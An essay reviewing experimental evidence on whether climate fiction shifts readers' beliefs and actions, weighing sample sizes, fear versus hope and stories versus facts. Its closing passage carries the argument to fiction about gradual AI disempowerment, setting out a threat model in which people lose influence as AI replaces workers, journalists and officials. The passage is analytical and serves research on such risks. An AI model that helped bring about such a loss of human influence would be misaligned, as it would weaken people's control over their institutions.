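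A randomised experiment could settle the matter, but no published one seems to have assigned people to read a whole climate novel. The Finnish researchers used essays, a survey and interviews, without a randomised comparison group. The difficulty is largely practical. Suppose researchers post *Flight Behavior* to half their volunteers and an unrelated novel to the other half. If *Flight Behavior* shifts the beliefs of those who finish it by 0.3 standard deviations, and everyone finishes, the researchers need about 175 people per group to detect the effect. If only half finish and the others are unaffected, the average effect falls to 0.15 and they need about 700 per group.

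Researchers can't solve this by excluding the people who gave up, because those who finish a climate novel are likely to be the ones who liked it, and comparing them with everyone in the other group would bring back self-selection. They would have to count everyone they sent a book to, including those who didn't read it. They would also need to wait several weeks for people to finish, then another month for the retest, and more people would drop out at every stage. This is expensive, but a well-funded team could do it. Page and colleagues had about 6,000 participants in their experiment on a short film.

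### Would many stories add up?

In reply, Schneider-Mayerson also argues for a constant stream of climate stories. He told Grist that journalism, fiction and film "tend to have a compounding effect".

How much the stories would add up depends on how quickly the effect of each one fades. Suppose every story raises worry by a *d* of 0.2, a person reads one a month, and a fraction *r* of the effect survives until the next. After many months, her worry just after a story will be higher by

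0.2 × (1 + *r* + *r*² + …) = 0.2 / (1 − *r*)

If half the effect survives each month, the total settles at 0.4, twice the effect of one story, and falls back to 0.2 before the next one. If only 5% survives, the total settles at 0.21, and the twentieth story does little more than replace the faded effect of the nineteenth. The difference would matter a lot to a campaigner, but the 2020 retest can't distinguish the two cases, because a surviving effect of 0.1 would probably have been too small to detect.

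The sum also assumes that the tenth story has as much effect as the first. That seems unlikely, since readers who are already very worried have less room to become more worried, and familiar scenes of flooded cities may begin to bore them. But stories could also reinforce each other. A reader who has pictured a drought in "The Tamarisk Hunter" may pay more attention to a news report about the Colorado River, and the report may revive the worry that the story caused.

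The 2020 experiment is a partial test of that last possibility. During the month after reading the story, the participants presumably saw news reports and films and had conversations about the climate as usual, any of which could have revived the story's effect. If ordinary media were enough to make a single story's effect last, the people who had read about the drought should have stayed ahead of the control group, but the researchers couldn't detect a lead. Perhaps the reinforcement has to be stronger or more frequent than most Americans get.

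Evidence on longer exposure mostly comes from teaching. *Teaching Climate Change Through Fiction, Data and Lived Experiences* describes a ten-week university course whose second half was about climate fiction. Students read short stories and novels set in the future and compared the characters' problems with scientific projections. They answered survey questions in weeks 1 and 10, and their teachers compared the answers with national polls. Any change could come from the fiction, the data, the teaching or the fact that these students had signed up for a course on climate change. National polls can't replace a control group because they don't show how similar students would have changed without the course.

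A proper test would randomly assign people to read no climate stories, one, or one a week for two months. Everyone would read the same number of stories, with unrelated ones making up the difference. The researchers would then wait a month and measure everyone again. If the people who had read eight climate stories were still clearly more worried than those who had read one, the case for a constant stream of climate fiction would be much stronger. The researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group to come back, or 4,710 in total, to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 with a simple comparison of averages. That is nearly three times the number who took part in the 2020 experiment.

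## Whether fiction persuades better than facts

The 2020 experiment on climate fiction didn't test whether fiction persuades better than facts, because no participant read the same information as plain fact. A campaigner therefore can't use it to decide whether funding a novel or a series of articles would persuade people more.

### What a story has to beat

Suppose people who read an unrelated story rate their worry about climate change at 4.5 out of 7 on average, and people who read a climate story average 4.8. The climate story had an effect, but if a third group reads the same information as an article and also averages 4.8, putting it into a story added nothing. Without the third group, a researcher would probably attribute the increase to the use of fiction.

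Leaving out the unrelated story can cause the opposite mistake. If the article irritates its readers and their average falls to 4.3, a climate story that leaves its readers' average unchanged at 4.5 will score higher than the article even though it didn't raise their average worry.

An experiment therefore needs all three groups, and many have only two. Gustafson and colleagues compared the North Carolina sportsman's radio story with a word-sorting task. This was a fair test of whether the story had any effect, but it couldn't show that a factual report would have had a smaller one.

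Researchers also have to decide how closely the story should match the factual text. Using the same facts in both isolates the effect of the story form, but the story may read like a leaflet. Comparing a good example of each can show which works better, but not why, because the two will also differ in content and tone.

### George's vegan lunch

*Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations* describes an experiment with all three groups, which researchers at the London School of Economics (LSE) ran with 1,085 British adults in March 2022. They preregistered it, meaning that they recorded their plan for analysing the data in advance. They randomly assigned each person to one of five conditions:

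- The first group read a text of 800 to 900 words adapted from an IPCC report, about climate change and how new diets and energy systems could limit it.
- The second read a story of the same length about a man called George, who eats a vegan lunch and signs a petition asking his organisation to aim for net-zero emissions.
- The third listened to a recording of that story.
- The fourth watched it as an animation lasting five and a half minutes.
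- The fifth read about a day in George's life that had nothing to do with the environment.

Of the three groups that read something, the IPCC text's readers supported climate policies most. Their average support for ten policies, including taxes on carbon and meat, was 4.78 out of 7, compared with 4.45 for readers of each story (*d* = 0.21 against the climate story, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.40). When asked to imagine hosting a family picnic, they also rated themselves more likely than the climate story's readers did to make it meatless or zero-waste (3.85 versus 3.52, *d* = 0.20, interval 0.01 to 0.39). The researchers found no reliable differences between the three groups in donations or in plans for collective action, such as contacting officials.

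Both of the significant results are only barely significant. With about 217 people per group, a difference has to reach roughly 0.19 to be significant, and neither result would have remained significant after correcting for testing four main outcomes. So the evidence that the facts beat the story is weak. The story also did poorly, since the best estimate of its effect on policy support, compared with George's ordinary day, is zero.

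The animation did better on donations. Participants had earned £1 each and could give any part of it to an environmental charity. The researchers drew five people at random and paid out their choices at twenty times the value. People who had watched the animation gave 47p on average, compared with 39p in the control group (*d* = 0.24, interval 0.05 to 0.43) and 41p among those who had only listened.

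This result is also uncertain. The overall test comparing the three versions of the story with the control was not significant (*p* = 0.09), and viewers didn't give reliably more than people who had read the same story as text. The researchers suggest that donations rose because of the story and the video together, since the story had no such effect as text or as a recording. But they didn't animate the IPCC text, and an animated version of it with the same music might have raised just as much.

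### Other direct comparisons

*Stories vs. facts* (Morris, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) reached a more favourable conclusion about stories. In its first study, 158 people in a Danish laboratory read a story, an informational text with the same environmental content and length, or a neutral article about the construction of a university, and the researchers then recorded their behaviour. Compared with readers of the informational text, story readers had about twice the odds of recycling and of subscribing to a Greenpeace newsletter. They also gave more of their payment to charity (*d* = 0.21).

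With about 52 people per group, the confidence interval for donations runs from −0.18 to 0.59. In groups this small, even an observed doubling of the odds is compatible with no real difference. Most of the measures favoured the story, but some may reflect goodwill towards the researchers. For example, story readers were more likely to tidy their desks as instructed and to answer an unpaid survey six weeks later. Morris and colleagues take the higher response rate as a sign that the story's effect had lasted, but these readers may have enjoyed the experiment more.

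The other two studies compared real videos from climate communicators. They defined a story by its form, with a character pursuing a goal, so a true story could count. In the second study, 315 Americans watched either story-like or informational videos. Those who watched the story-like videos were much more absorbed (*d* = 0.64) but no more willing to give a few minutes of their time to climate research. In the third, 81 Americans could donate after each video by pouring pennies from one cup into another, and story form had no direct effect on how much they gave. The researchers argue that stories with unhappy endings raised donations by slowing viewers' hearts, but this is a mediation result with a tiny reported effect (*d* = 0.02). Their conclusion that stories "consistently outperformed factual narratives" at encouraging action goes well beyond their data.

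In *Engaging people on climate change*, Wong-Parodi and Feygina (2021) gave 438 Americans texts about warming at the North Pole, and both the factual and emotional versions stirred readers' feelings. The emotional versions described harm to polar animals or to Santa Claus and his reindeer, according to the literature review in the LSE article. Participants were no more likely to donate or sign up for emails after reading these stories than after reading scientific information, and the stories seemed to reduce their intentions to act.

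*Using Fiction and Nonfiction Readings in Climate Change Education* (Singer, Kirby and Rappolee, 2023) compared the effects of fiction and nonfiction on undergraduates. On average, students' beliefs, sense of risk and intentions rose with both kinds of reading, and the change in intentions didn't differ significantly between the two. The researchers saw trends that made fiction worth exploring further, but they described their study as exploratory.

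The most precise comparison comes from Powdthavee and colleagues' trial of AI-written letters. The parents in the main analysis all read about two versions of 2050, one in which the public had supported climate policies and one in which it had rejected them. The factual report described each future in short bullet points. One letter came from an unnamed person living in 2050, and another seemed to come from the parent's own child. In the report on the bad future, wildfires destroy the remaining forests, while in the child's letter, the forest where the child had hoped to get married burned down in 2039.

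The letters raised readers' empathy with people living in 2050 by a *d* of about 0.4 compared with the report. But support for the climate policies was almost identical, at 5.78 out of 7 after the report, 5.78 after the stranger's letter and 5.73 after the child's. Parents could also give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity, and about 46% did so after the report and 50% after either letter. With the two letters combined, the gap is 4 percentage points (interval about −1 to 9), so the letters may have raised donations slightly.

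The trial had no group that read about something unrelated, so we can't tell whether the letters failed to raise policy support or raised it as much as the report did.

The table shows the results of the main comparisons. The last column gives the difference between story and facts that each study had an 80% chance of detecting, calculated with the formula used for the one-month retest.

| Experiment | Attitudes and intentions | Behaviour | Detectable difference (*d*) |
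|---|---|---|---|
| *Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations*, written story | Facts ahead on policy support and individual intentions | No reliable difference in donations | 0.27 |
| Morris and colleagues, first study | Not compared | Story ahead on most measures, but imprecisely | 0.55 |
| Morris and colleagues, second study | Not compared | No difference in time donated | 0.32 |
| Wong-Parodi and Feygina | Stories seemed to lower intentions | No difference in donations or sign-ups | 0.27 at best |
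| Powdthavee and colleagues | No difference in policy support | No reliable difference in donations | 0.17 |

All of these studies would probably have missed an advantage of 0.1, whether it favoured stories or facts.

### What other climate messages achieve

Few climate messages do much better than an advantage of 0.1, even though it may sound too small to matter. The best comparison comes from the megastudy, a large experiment that tests many messages against the same control group.

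In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested eleven interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Experts had proposed the interventions, which included describing climate change as close to home, stressing the scientific consensus and asking people to write a letter to a child of the future. None of the interventions used fiction, though the control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

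The most effective intervention for belief in climate change raised it by 2.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the most effective one for policy support raised that by 2.6 points. Willingness to share climate information on social media rose by up to 12 percentage points. But none of the interventions increased the number of trees people earned by doing a tedious number-checking task, and several reduced it.

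The LSE study's gap of 0.33 points on a scale from 1 to 7 is 5.5% of the scale's length, so the IPCC text's lead over both stories was about twice the megastudy's best result for policy support. The comparison is rough, because the two studies asked about different policies, and the megastudy's leading interventions worked better in the United States and similar countries than in the world as a whole. But it is another reason to suspect that the LSE figure is too high. Small studies often overestimate the effects they detect, because only large estimates reach statistical significance in a small sample.

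Even the letters trial looks less decisive on this scale. The stranger's letter could have raised policy support by anywhere from 3 points less to 3 points more than the report did, so the trial doesn't rule out an advantage for the letter as large as the one the megastudy's best intervention had over the Dickens passage.

ScienceUpFirst, a Canadian project that counters misinformation, summarises a second megastudy, with 13,000 Americans. It was a registered report, meaning a journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected their data. Persuasive messages changed people's beliefs about climate change but not their donations. The most successful messages stressed that scientists agree about human-caused warming and warned readers about fake debates meant to hide that agreement. Factual claims can therefore be among the most persuasive messages, at least for beliefs. Fiction is also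 not unusual when it changes what people say about the climate but not what they give, since these messages had the same result.

### Why the results disagree

Chance could explain much of the disagreement. If stories had an advantage of 0.2 standard deviations over facts, a study with 217 people per group would find a significant difference only about 55% of the time, and one with 52 per group only about 17%. We would also expect roughly these mixed results if stories and facts of this kind were about equally persuasive.

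The stories may also have been too weak to give fiction a fair test. The LSE researchers wrote George's day themselves and acknowledge that it may not represent what novelists write. Its readers were no more absorbed than readers of the IPCC text, and absorption is supposed to be what makes stories persuasive. Similarly, the letters didn't make the future more vivid to parents than bullet points did. However, a better story might not have changed the result. The story-like videos in the second study by Morris and colleagues were clearly more absorbing than the informational ones, but they didn't make viewers more willing to help.

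All of these stories were also short, and George has nothing to struggle against. A novel might be more persuasive, but so might a factual book of the same length. No published experiment seems to have compared the two.

Longer messages also make the experiments harder to interpret. In the 63-country megastudy, the interventions that reduced tree planting were the ones that took the most time, and participants may have been less patient by the end. In an unplanned analysis that adjusted for time, Vlasceanu and colleagues found that five of the other interventions appeared to increase tree planting. A researcher who compares a twenty-minute story with a two-minute article could easily conclude that the story didn't persuade readers when they were only tired.

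The medium might also matter. In the LSE experiment, only the animated version of the story raised donations above the control group's. This fits the meta-analysis of health messages, where printed stories had no reliable effect. However, a recording of George's story did no better than the text, and in the study by Morris and colleagues, the story-like videos' advantage was mostly in how absorbing people found them. If video makes the difference, these findings are much more useful to filmmakers than to novelists.

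Facts can be more explicit than stories. An IPCC summary can name a policy and explain what it would achieve, while a story usually has to leave readers to work this out. The LSE researchers note that their factual text described large-scale solutions and their story described one man's choices, which might explain why only the facts raised support for policies. But this doesn't explain the picnic result. George chooses a vegan lunch because he has read about the emissions from red meat, yet people who read his story were no keener on a meatless picnic than the control group.

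Making a story's message more explicit may not help, because readers who notice that they are being lectured may start to argue against it. But readers can miss an unstated message, as the Finnish students did when they studied *Memory of Water* without connecting it with the environmental crisis. Researchers could test whether explicitness helps by giving some readers a story in which a character explains a carbon tax and others the same story without that scene.

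The answer also depends on which outcome researchers measure. In the letters trial, fiction clearly did better than facts on empathy, about equally well on policy support, and may have done slightly better on donations. The LSE researchers suggest using scientific information to build support for policies and video stories to encourage personal action. That is reasonable, but it is based on the results of one experiment, and the other studies give it little support. Wong-Parodi and Feygina also measured behaviour and found no advantage for stories.

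Tone is another possible explanation. George's story is cheerful, while the IPCC text made people much sadder (*d* = 1.29) and guiltier (*d* = 1.03), contrary to the usual assumption that fiction is more emotional than facts. The experiment may have compared a worrying message with a pleasant one more than facts with fiction.

### Readers who choose fiction

Supporters of climate fiction can reply that all these experiments leave out its main advantage because they used forced exposure, meaning that the researchers decided what people read. Outside an experiment, someone who would never open an IPCC summary might choose to read a thriller about drought.

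Forced-exposure experiments can estimate how much a text shifts its readers, but not how many people would read it outside the experiment. Suppose an article shifts its readers twice as much as a novel does, but five times as many people who aren't yet worried read the novel. The novel then produces two and a half times as much change in total.

But the case for fiction then depends on who reads it, and the evidence on that isn't encouraging. About three-quarters of the climate fiction readers in Schneider-Mayerson's survey were already concerned about climate change, and the German participants who rated blurbs preferred the non-fiction on average. Novels also have to compete with news reports, documentaries and popular science books, which many people choose, and not just with IPCC summaries, which few people read for pleasure.

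People who choose a thriller because they want to be absorbed may also be more affected by it than people paid to read it for a survey, or less if they are already Alarmed.

The letters trial provides a little incidental evidence about whether people keep reading when they can stop. Parents could skip one or both of their texts, and Powdthavee and colleagues had planned in advance to analyse only those who opened both. Of the 2,422 parents who passed the quality checks, 1,654 opened both: 659 in the report group, 515 in the stranger's letter group and 480 in the child's letter group. If the 2,422 were split equally among the groups, about 82% of the report group opened both texts, compared with 64% of the stranger's letter group and 59% of the child's letter group.

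The letters were longer than the bullet points, and some parents may have disliked giving an AI their child's name. Taking a survey is also very different from choosing a novel. Still, these figures don't support the idea that people will stay with a story when they would abandon the facts. If the parents who read both letters were especially interested in the subject, the unequal dropout should have made the letters look more persuasive than they were.

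To measure the effect of choice directly, researchers could describe a climate story, a factual article and an unrelated story, ask people which they would rather read, and then assign one at random regardless of their answer. This would show how many people want the climate story and how much it affects those who do. If 30% preferred it, each group would need about 1,300 people to include 390 who did, enough to detect an effect of 0.2 on those readers. The total of 3,900 people is feasible. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, recruited 31,324 Americans to compare 17 ways of encouraging climate action, according to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026).

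## Whether changed beliefs lead to action, and the part played by fear and hope

Page and colleagues cite a 2021 report in which 28% of registered American voters said they would be willing to contact government officials about climate change, but only 8% said they had done so in the past year. A novel that makes a reader willing to contact officials has changed her intentions, but it has no effect on politics unless she actually contacts them. Authors and researchers disagree about which feelings would lead her to do so.

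### Is fear or comfort the bigger risk?

Many novelists share Cameron Brick's worry that frightening fiction makes people disconnect when it shows no way out. Janice Pariat, an Indian novelist who writes about environmental damage in her home state of Meghalaya, told Mongabay India that fear "slides into despair at some point". The same article quotes the writer Redfern Jon Barrett: "No work of dystopian fiction has ever stopped the scenarios it portrays from happening."

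Barrett's claim is hard to check, because if a dystopian novel did help to prevent a disaster, there would be no disaster to point to. The readers Schneider-Mayerson (2018) surveyed mostly felt bad after reading their books and reported small changes such as new shopping bags, but his survey couldn't show that the bad feelings caused the changes.

Other people think fear is necessary, because someone who feels safe has no reason to act. They see comforting stories as the bigger risk, because these could leave readers complacent. Jagadish Thaker, who studies climate communication at the University of Queensland, takes a middle position. He told Mongabay India that frightening stories are "good for attention, not for action", and that people also need to feel they can do something.

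### When a threat leads to action

Thaker's position comes from the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992 to explain why frightening health messages sometimes backfire. In this model, people who receive a warning first judge how serious the danger is and how likely it is to affect them. If they think the danger is minor or remote, they ignore the warning. The marketing designer in Arkansas who read *The Water Knife* found the drought plausible but felt fairly safe in the mid-South.

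If the danger seems both serious and close, a reader becomes frightened and judges whether a remedy would work and whether she could carry it out. Together these judgments form her efficacy belief. If she believes both, she acts to reduce the danger. Otherwise she tries to reduce the fear, for example by deciding that the author exaggerated or by putting the book down.

In this model, fear can increase or reduce action, depending on the reader. Suppose a bleak story raises the intention to act by 0.4 points among readers with a strong efficacy belief and lowers it by 0.4 points among the rest. If half the readers have a strong belief, the average doesn't change. If only 18% do, it falls by about 0.26 points (0.18 × 0.4 − 0.82 × 0.4). That figure is realistic for political action, since 18% of Page and colleagues' participants agreed, before the experiment, that the US government responds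 when groups of citizens push for policy on issues like climate change.

A sense of efficacy is harder to create in climate messages than in most health messages. A frightened smoker can stop smoking, but a reader can't stop global warming alone, so she has to believe that other people will act too and that governments or companies will respond.

The model also doesn't predict which danger people will try to reduce. The chemist who read *The Healer* and the man who commented on Karen Russell's story both responded by thinking of ways to protect themselves or their families. Both responses fit the model, but neither would reduce emissions.

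"Fear" may also be too broad a word. *Fear motivates and dread stalls*, a survey-based study of just over 400 people, compared ten emotions with people's views and behaviour. Fear was associated with more support for climate policies and dread with less. Fear might turn into dread when people see no remedy. But the study measured feelings people already had, not feelings caused by a climate message, so it can't show what a frightening novel would do. The emotions also didn't reliably predict how people performed on a task the researchers used as a stand-in for climate action.

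### A novel with both fear and hope

If the model is right, the best climate story should both frighten readers and give them hope. Małecki, Schneider-Mayerson, Thaker and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The role of hope and fear in the impact of climate fiction*, with 2,268 people in India and the United States. They compared dystopian fiction, meant to frighten, with utopian fiction, meant to give hope, and with a mixture they call "ambitopian".

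The study used Kim Stanley Robinson's *The Ministry for the Future*, according to Mongabay India. The novel suits the purpose because it opens with a heatwave that kills millions in India and later shows officials, bankers and activists slowly bringing emissions down. TriplePundit reports that the study's readers were already concerned about the climate.

In *The impact of Dystopian and Utopian Climate Fiction on Emotions and Attitudes*, a conference summary of the planned study, Małecki predicted that dystopian and utopian stories would each make readers less willing to act than a control group, and that only a combination of the two would make them more willing. The published article also predicted that the combination would work best.

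It didn't, and among Americans the dystopian text produced stronger intentions to act than the mixture did. The mixture did make readers in both countries feel hope and fear, so a failure to evoke those emotions can't explain the result.

This is evidence against the idea that bleak fiction needs a hopeful part to be effective, at least for Americans who already care. It is weaker evidence that bleak fiction makes people act, because the difference between the two climate texts could come from the dystopian one raising intentions or the mixed one lowering them.

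The extended parallel process model could still be correct. Concerned readers may have already believed they could help, so the hopeful passages would have given them nothing they lacked and left less space for frightening ones. Researchers could test this by measuring people's efficacy beliefs before they read. If the model is right, the dystopian text should do worst among readers with the weakest efficacy beliefs.

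In India, the mixture increased intentions to act indirectly, through hope and fear. This result comes from a mediation analysis, which is weak evidence that the emotions caused the change. An indirect effect also doesn't mean that Indians who read the mixture were more willing to act than those who read something else. Mongabay India's summary says that ambitopian fiction "may be most effective in inspiring action", which is more than the results support.

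Hope did no better than fear with younger listeners. In *Hope or fear?* (2026), Koolen, van Amelsvoort and colleagues had 142 children listen to either hopeful or fearful passages from Hannah Gold's *The Last Bear*, a children's novel about a girl who befriends a polar bear stranded on an Arctic island. The children's attitudes didn't change, and their intention to act on climate change fell slightly, whichever passages they heard.

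All 142 children heard part of the book, so the study had no control group to show how their answers would have changed without it. Children who answer questions about good behaviour in class may become less eager as the session goes on. With about 71 children per group, the study also had a good chance of detecting a difference between the effects of hope and fear only if it was at least close to medium in size (a *d* of about 0.47). And a story in which a girl tries to save a starving bear is bound to cause both hope and fear. The children reported many different emotions after both kinds of passage, so the researchers ask whether anyone can study the two separately.

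### Characters who act on purpose

An author can also show a character doing something about the problem. Sabherwal and Shreedhar, in *Stories of intentional action mobilise climate policy support and action intentions* (2022), tested whether the character's motive matters. They randomly assigned 903 British adults to short stories about everyday behaviour. In one, the main characters behaved in environmentally friendly ways because they cared about the environment. In two others, the characters did so to gain status or to protect their health. The fourth was a control story.

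Readers of the story about deliberate environmentalists supported climate policies more than the other groups did, and had stronger intentions to act, both alone and with others. This may be partly because they identified more with the characters, though that is another mediation result.

A person who cycles to work for her health cuts emissions as much as one who does it for the climate. If the motive makes the difference, authors who hide the environmental message to avoid lecturing may lose some of the effect. That would be a problem for Schneider-Mayerson's suggestion that authors who want to reach sceptics should stop marketing their books as climate fiction, although a novel can have an environmentalist heroine without being marketed that way.

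But the result may not be reliable. George, in the LSE experiment, also acts on purpose, but the written story about him didn't raise support for climate policies. Both experiments had a little over 200 people per group, too few to measure a small effect precisely, so chance could explain their different results. Or George may be a less appealing character.

### Annie's march

Page and colleagues wrote a five-minute animation about the belief that is decisive in the model. A young woman called Annie loses her dog, Gilbert, in a heatwave. She is angry and has no hope that the government will act, until an elderly man organising a climate march persuades her that citizens in a democracy can demand change. Thousands of people march for Gilbert, Annie's interview is broadcast across the country, and a climate bill passes.

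The researchers randomly divided their participants into thirds. One third watched control videos with basic facts about emissions, another also learned about the Inflation Reduction Act, and the last learned about the law and then watched Annie's story. All the participants already thought that people cause climate change but didn't know how much progress the government had made on it that year. Most were very worried, and only 9% were Republicans, so the results are about motivating people who already agree.

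Learning about the law alone had no effect on what people did. It made them feel happier and more peaceful, and slightly less keen on further government action (by 0.11 standard deviations). This supports the worry about comfort, though the evidence comes from a factual message. Annie's story made people sadder and angrier than the news alone did, but also less anxious and much more motivated (by 0.6 standard deviations). The story is hard to classify as hopeful or frightening, since it contains a death, a grievance and a victory.

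The researchers then gave people several chances to act:

- One participant would win $80 and could promise any part of it to a group campaigning for climate policy. Viewers of the story promised $2.88 more than people who had only learned about the law, a rise of 19% compared with the control group's average of $14.94.
- About 8% of the control group clicked a link to a map of upcoming climate marches. Watching the story raised the share by 4.3 percentage points, or 54%. The researchers added this option halfway through the study.
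- About 15% of the control group clicked through to a website for emailing Congress. The story had no detectable effect, and the researchers could rule out a change of more than 2.3 percentage points.

One to four days later, the participants took another survey, which the researchers disguised as an unrelated study of politics. Nobody indicated noticing the connection, so people were probably not trying to please the researchers. Viewers of the story still believed more strongly that citizens' movements can bring change, and still promised about 16% more of a possible prize to climate campaigning. They promised more to other causes too, which suggests the story had increased their faith in campaigning in general.

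Viewers also came away thinking that contacting politicians was more effective, but they were no more likely to visit the website for emailing Congress. In the later survey, they were not detectably more likely to download a guide to contacting legislators. They were more interested in marches, the one form of protest Annie takes part in. Schneider-Mayerson's advice to show characters taking effective action therefore looks good, but readers may copy the particular action without taking up other kinds.

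This is the best evidence so far that fiction can affect behaviour on climate change, but the behaviour was very easy. Only one person in about 6,000 would win the $80, so promising an extra $2.88 cost each participant about a twentieth of a cent on average. Clicking on a map takes a second, and the researchers didn't find out whether anyone marched.

The experiment also can't show that Annie's story worked because it was fiction. The comparison video explained what the new law would do, while the story explained how citizens might get such a law passed, so a factual report on a successful march might have had the same effect. Page and colleagues acknowledge that the music and animation may also have contributed.

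### Which messages move people to act

The advocacy megastudy compared 17 messages on the same outcomes, including some about successful campaigns. Goldwert and colleagues randomly assigned American participants to one of the messages or to a control video about tying knots. They then offered everyone a series of climate actions and grouped most of these actions into three kinds of advocacy. Public advocacy included sharing a video and committing to attend marches. Political advocacy included signing a petition and writing to a representative. Financial advocacy meant donating and committing to leave banks that fund fossil fuels.

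None of the messages was fiction. The closest were short, real-life stories meant to cause hope and anger. In one, residents protest against dirty heating fuel until the authorities ban it and help poorer households replace their stoves. In another, a celebrity criticises plastic bags while travelling by private jet. Another message used part of a magazine article about exhausted migrating birds falling from the sky over Florida.

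The table compares these two with four other messages, using results from the study and its supplement. The three advocacy columns give the increase over the control group on a 0–100 scale. The last two columns show real behaviour.

| Message | Public | Political | Financial | Wrote to a representative (control: 41%) | Increase in donations, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint action works and feels good | 10 | 6 | 6 | 43% (not significant) | 7 points |
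| Keep America's nature pure and sacred | 8 | 5 | 6 | 43% (not significant) | 7 points |
| Climate change is frightening and unjust, but action helps | 6 | 4 | 4 | 46% | 5 points |
| True stories of hope and anger | 6 | 4 | 4 | 45% | 5 points |
| Protecting nature is patriotic | 5 | 4 | 3 | 47% | 4 points |
| Migrating birds | 5 | 3 | 5 | 41% (not significant) | 7 points |

The most consistently effective message combined efficacy with positive emotion. It described successful campaigns and asked people to remember or imagine making friends through climate action. Goldwert and colleagues tested the two parts separately in follow-up experiments, and neither worked as well as the combination. The message that combined efficacy with fear was less effective at promoting public advocacy, although the extended parallel process model recommends that combination.

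However, the winning message had an unfair advantage. In it, the researchers asked people whether sharing a video, donating and marching help to fight climate change, and explained that they do. Minutes later, the researchers asked them to share a video, donate and commit to marching. Some of the increase may come from a wish to be consistent or polite.

The ranking also changes when the outcome takes effort. The message that ranked first overall didn't detectably increase the number of people who wrote to a representative, while the frightening one did. The difference between the two messages could be due to chance, so this isn't good evidence that fear works better. But the overall ranking doesn't show that hope works better for every kind of action, either.

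People who saw activists fighting coal mines and then wrote about a bad experience of their own donated more than the control group, but fewer of them wrote to a representative (about 38%). The share was also lower among people who had written a letter to a child about the future (about 37%), perhaps because they were tired of writing. A message can therefore increase one climate action and reduce another in the same people, and a study that measures only donations will not detect this.

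The true stories of hope and anger did fairly well, about as well as the frightening message. But when Goldwert and colleagues adjust for party, age and other traits in their supplement, the stories' effect on political advocacy shrinks to 1 point and is no longer significant. The political effects of the frightening and patriotic messages also shrink and lose significance. The adjusted analysis had to leave out people who quit before giving their details, which may also have contributed to the change.

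Republicans responded little to most messages. The main exception was the appeal to purity, which increased their financial advocacy by 7 points. A novelist who wants conservatives to act might do better writing about a heroine who thinks the forest is sacred than about a flooded city, though nobody has tested that with fiction.

The megastudy provides little evidence on whether these effects last. Only about a quarter of participants returned after two weeks, and the researchers detected no remaining effects on advocacy.

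### From intention to behaviour

People's stated commitments went well beyond most of their actions. By the researchers' count, 65% of the megastudy's control group committed to attending climate marches, although the average commitment was only 38 out of 100. Just 22% said they had signed up for a climate group's newsletter, even though signing up takes less than a minute.

Even acting on a belief was easier in these experiments than it is elsewhere. In the control group, 41% wrote to a representative, about five times the share of voters (8%) who said they had contacted an official in a whole year. The researchers had asked participants to write and delivered the letters for them. Someone who finishes a novel at home has to find the address and write without being asked.

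*Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations* notes that few experiments on climate fiction measure behaviour, and that most of the evidence concerns self-reported emotions, attitudes and intentions. The main results on mixing fear with hope, on *The Last Bear* and on deliberate environmentalists all come from self-reports.

When researchers have offered people a real choice, the effects have been small and inconsistent. The animations about Annie and George raised donations, but George's written story and the AI-generated letters didn't reliably do so. There is still no good experimental evidence that reading a climate story makes people do more about climate change.

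That may be partly because behaviour is much harder to study. Suppose a novel raises the share of readers willing to contact an official from 28% to 33%. If 8 in every 28 willing readers make contact, and the newly willing do so at the same rate, then among 1,000 readers, 50 more are willing and about 14 more make contact, which raises the share who do so from 8% to 9.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, researchers need about 1,300 people per group for willingness and about 6,400 for behaviour.

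## What the results predict about fiction on gradual AI disempowerment

Climate novelists try to make readers care about a harm that builds up slowly and has no single villain. Some AI researchers worry about a similar harm. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in each, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. The research on climate fiction allows some predictions about stories meant to make readers worry about this, but differences between the two subjects could make those predictions wrong.

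### How people could lose influence without a takeover

The argument starts from why institutions respond to people. People can vote and choose what to buy, but it may matter more that companies and governments need them. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century. A company that treats its staff badly risks a strike, and a government that ruins its citizens loses tax revenue, officials and soldiers.

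Suppose a country's largest firms replace most of their staff with AI, because competitors that do so work faster and charge less. Nobody means any harm, and the products improve. But the remaining staff can no longer win much by striking, and the firms spend some of their profits on lobbying against limits on AI. Newspapers and broadcasters also use AI to write and select most of what people see, so fewer journalists are left to question what the firms say.

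The government then changes too. Suppose taxes on wages once supplied 80% of its revenue, so a month-long general strike would have cost it most of that month's income. If they now supply 10%, it could easily withstand the same strike. AI systems also do much of the work of officials and police, who might once have refused an unjust order. Elections still take place, but politicians rely on AI to draft laws, and they would lose less than before by weakening voters' rights.

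Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which rely largely on revenue from sources such as oil. These states depend less on taxes and tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the government responded by taxing the firms and paying everybody an income, people would depend on the state for money just as the state came to need them less. They also expect prosperity to hide the problem for a while. People could be richer than ever while having less and less say in what the economy produces, and in one simplified model, wages rise at first and collapse only later. A novelist would therefore have to make readers uneasy about years in which the characters' lives are getting better.

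*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two versions of the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, including the one discussed here, and notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A gripping novel could persuade readers that gradual disempowerment is likely without giving them any reason to think so.

### The belief a story would have to change

A story about gradual AI disempowerment would have to convince readers, roughly, that people have a say in how society runs largely because society needs them, and that they could lose that say for good once AI makes them unnecessary. Worry about AI in general is too broad a measure of whether the story has worked.

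This is very different from fear of a hostile machine. In the familiar plot, a machine turns on its makers, and people can hardly fail to notice that they have lost control. Someone who fears that might relax on hearing that engineers had learned to make AI obedient. Kulveit and colleagues argue that obedience would not be enough, because the firms, the broadcasters and the government in the example could all be using systems that do exactly as they are told. A story could therefore make a reader much more frightened of AI without bringing them any closer to the belief its author intended.

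A reader could also believe the prediction and not mind it. If the characters are healthy, safe and well entertained, she may decide that these benefits make up for their loss of influence. Climate novelists seldom have this problem, because few readers need persuading that a drought is bad.

### What climate stories show about slow harm

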